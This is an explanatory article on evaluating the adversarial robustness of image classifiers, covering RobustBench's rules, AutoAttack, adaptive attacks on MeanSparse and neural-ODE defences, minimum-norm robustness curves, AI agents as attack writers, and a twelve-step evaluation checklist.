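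The survey's figure of 84.03% for TRADES can't be a realistic estimate of robustness, because the original TRADES experiments had already found 56.61% under 20-step PGD. The attack's settings were probably at fault rather than its Carlini–Wagner loss, which gave a result within a point of PGD's on Mądry and colleagues' wide network. Sorting the survey's table by accuracy would put TRADES more than 20 points ahead of Carmon and colleagues' model, which is about six points more robust than TRADES.

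### RobustBench's rules

A fixed set of attacks can't suit every possible defence, so RobustBench restricts what it accepts. Croce and colleagues require three things of a classifier:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

These conditions roughly match the three types of obfuscated gradient. They exclude some legitimate ideas, as Croce and colleagues admit, but they make a standard test meaningful. A new entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its weights, marked as unverified.

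RobustBench records the lowest accuracy anyone has found with attacks other than AutoAttack. It also warns that AutoAttack may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. A defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, prompted this warning. Its published accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with most of the final drop coming from Square Attack, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

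### Attacks adapted to the defence

On RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, only five of 99 entries have a lowest known accuracy under attack that is more than 0.2 percentage points below their AutoAttack score. All five modify the network in unusual ways, such as adding a new operation or mixing two classifiers. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable on ordinary adversarially trained networks, although for many of them nobody may have tried very hard to find a stronger attack.

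Three of the five modify a model that is also on the list:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best-known attack | The model it modifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on the *Robust Principles* model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE, on Rebuffi and colleagues' model | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In each case the modification appears to help under AutoAttack, and the gain vanishes under an attack that takes the modification into account.

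In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) add an operation to an already trained network. For each channel, they measure the mean and standard deviation of the values entering an activation function, and replace every value within α standard deviations of the mean with the mean. They reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

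If a channel has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.20, and α is 0.25, values from 0.35 to 0.45 all become 0.40 and others pass unchanged. When an attacker pushes a value from 0.43 to 0.44, the output stays at 0.40, so the gradient is zero. Pushing the value to 0.46 would make the output jump to 0.46, but a gradient attack can't detect this from the zero gradient at 0.43.

The adapted attack on RobustBench uses backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real network forwards but, when computing gradients, replaces the non-smooth operation with a smooth one, such as the identity function. Auto-PGD with this change produced the 73.10% and 68.94% in the table. All the figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network worse, but they leave no evidence that it improved either of these two.

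Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and ran their own checks on a ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, MeanSparse with α = 0.2 raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack, and under it accuracy was still 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the unmodified network. Their attack adds a penalty for changing the values that MeanSparse would flatten, so it steers around the flat region. It doesn't recover the missing gradients, as the attack on RobustBench does. The gain on the ResNet-18 may be real, but an adaptive attack that fails to remove a gain isn't necessarily the right one. (Square Attack may also suffer from the flat regions, because it keeps a change only if the loss improves.)

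The neural-ODE defence builds on a model by Rebuffi and colleagues, adding a block whose output is the solution of a differential equation. A simple attack exposed its weakness by using Auto-PGD to make adversarial images on the original model. Many images that fool the original also fool the modified version, and the attacker never has to compute gradients through the new block. RobustBench reports the defence's accuracy under AutoAttack combined with these Auto-PGD images.

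For randomised defences, the usual adaptation is to average the gradient over many runs so that the noise cancels out. Croce and Hein used 20 runs per step. Adapting the test isn't always enough, and Croce and colleagues point out that later attacks broke several defences whose authors had tried to do so. An author who designs both the defence and the attack may overlook the same weakness in both.

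### Robustness at every radius

AutoAttack tests whether each image withstands attack at one chosen radius. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the shortest perturbation that causes an error. Suppose that for five images these lengths are 0, 3, 6, 10 and 14, in units of 1/255, where 0 means the network misclassifies the clean image. Robust accuracy at any radius is the share of images with a greater length, so it is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255. One run per image gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius. As with other attacks, the true curve may be lower.

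Scionis and colleagues, who showed that rankings depend strongly on the radius, build such curves from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks. One is a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks the ball after each success and expands it after each failure. Because running every attack to the end takes a lot of computation, they choose a combination step by step. At each step they give more forward and backward passes to the attack that improves the result most per pass, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes.

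They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. At the standard radii, the 12,000-pass version compares with AutoAttack as follows:

| Norm | Models where it equals or beats AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l_1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l_infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. On one ImageNet model, l_2 accuracy at a radius of 3 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the other attack, so AutoAttack can overestimate l_2 robustness. For l_infinity at the usual radius, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger. These tests used 1,000 images per model, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is a few images.

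The tester can also use the curves to decide early, because extra computation can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is below an established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without running the remaining passes. If the two curves are close, the tester can continue the same run.

Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing a radius, using the same area score as in their l_0 tests. An l_infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model from Gowal and colleagues came first for l_infinity but in the bottom half for the other three norms. The score depends on which other models are in the comparison, and an average over all radii can hide a weakness at the one that matters. All the attacks used are gradient-based, so the method doesn't handle masked gradients reliably and would need black-box attacks alongside it.

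### AI agents as testers

Writing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and there are far more defences than experts willing to break them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this work on their own. Their agent broke about three-quarters of the defences written as exercises but only about one in eight real ones, taken from the code of research papers. A stronger language model broke about a fifth of the real defences but fewer of the exercises than the first agent did, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on research code. These results date from March 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the results don't show what agents can do now.

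An automated test can only detect weaknesses that its attack exploits. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test but notes that FGSM gives only a partial assessment. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks would have passed such a test despite having no robustness to PGD.

### A checklist for a credible result

In the workshop paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to l_p-bounded perturbations "largely unsolved" after a decade of research, and add that many evaluations still lack rigour. Even the best CIFAR-10 models fail on about a quarter of images at 8/255, which supports the first claim. The lack of rigour is harder to excuse, because l_p robustness has a precise threat model, a simple measure of success and strong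 automatic attacks. Rando and colleagues contrast this with securing language models, where the problems are less clearly defined.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item, and that the sound defence by Mądry and colleagues fails some items. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how a paper can answer the checklist item by item. The list below combines Carlini and colleagues' advice with lessons from the cases above, in the order a tester would need them.

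1. State the norm, the radius and what the attacker knows. Check that every baseline uses the same radius, including small differences such as 0.031 and 8/255.
2. Choose the checkpoint on held-out images, and take clean and robust accuracy from that one checkpoint.
3. Run the full AutoAttack on the test set. FGSM, or the attack used in training, is not enough.
4. Plot accuracy against the radius. It should never rise, and it should reach zero at a very large radius.
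5. Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Check that PGD beats FGSM and that white-box attacks beat Square Attack and random noise.
6. If any of these checks fails, or if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, treat the score as unreliable and look for the cause.
7. List every part of the defence that is flat, random or iterative, and attack each one specifically. Replace flat operations with smooth ones in the backward pass, and average gradients over random ones.
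8. If the defence modifies an existing model, attack the original and try the resulting images on the new version. Compare the result with the original's best-known score.
9. Count an image as robust only if it withstands every attack tried, and report that figure as the main result.
10. Test the other norms as well, with minimum-norm curves if possible, and say which norm the model trained on.
11. Retrain the baseline with the same network, data and settings, and repeat both runs to see how much the scores vary by chance.
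12. Publish the weights, the code and the exact attack settings so that other people can try to lower the score.
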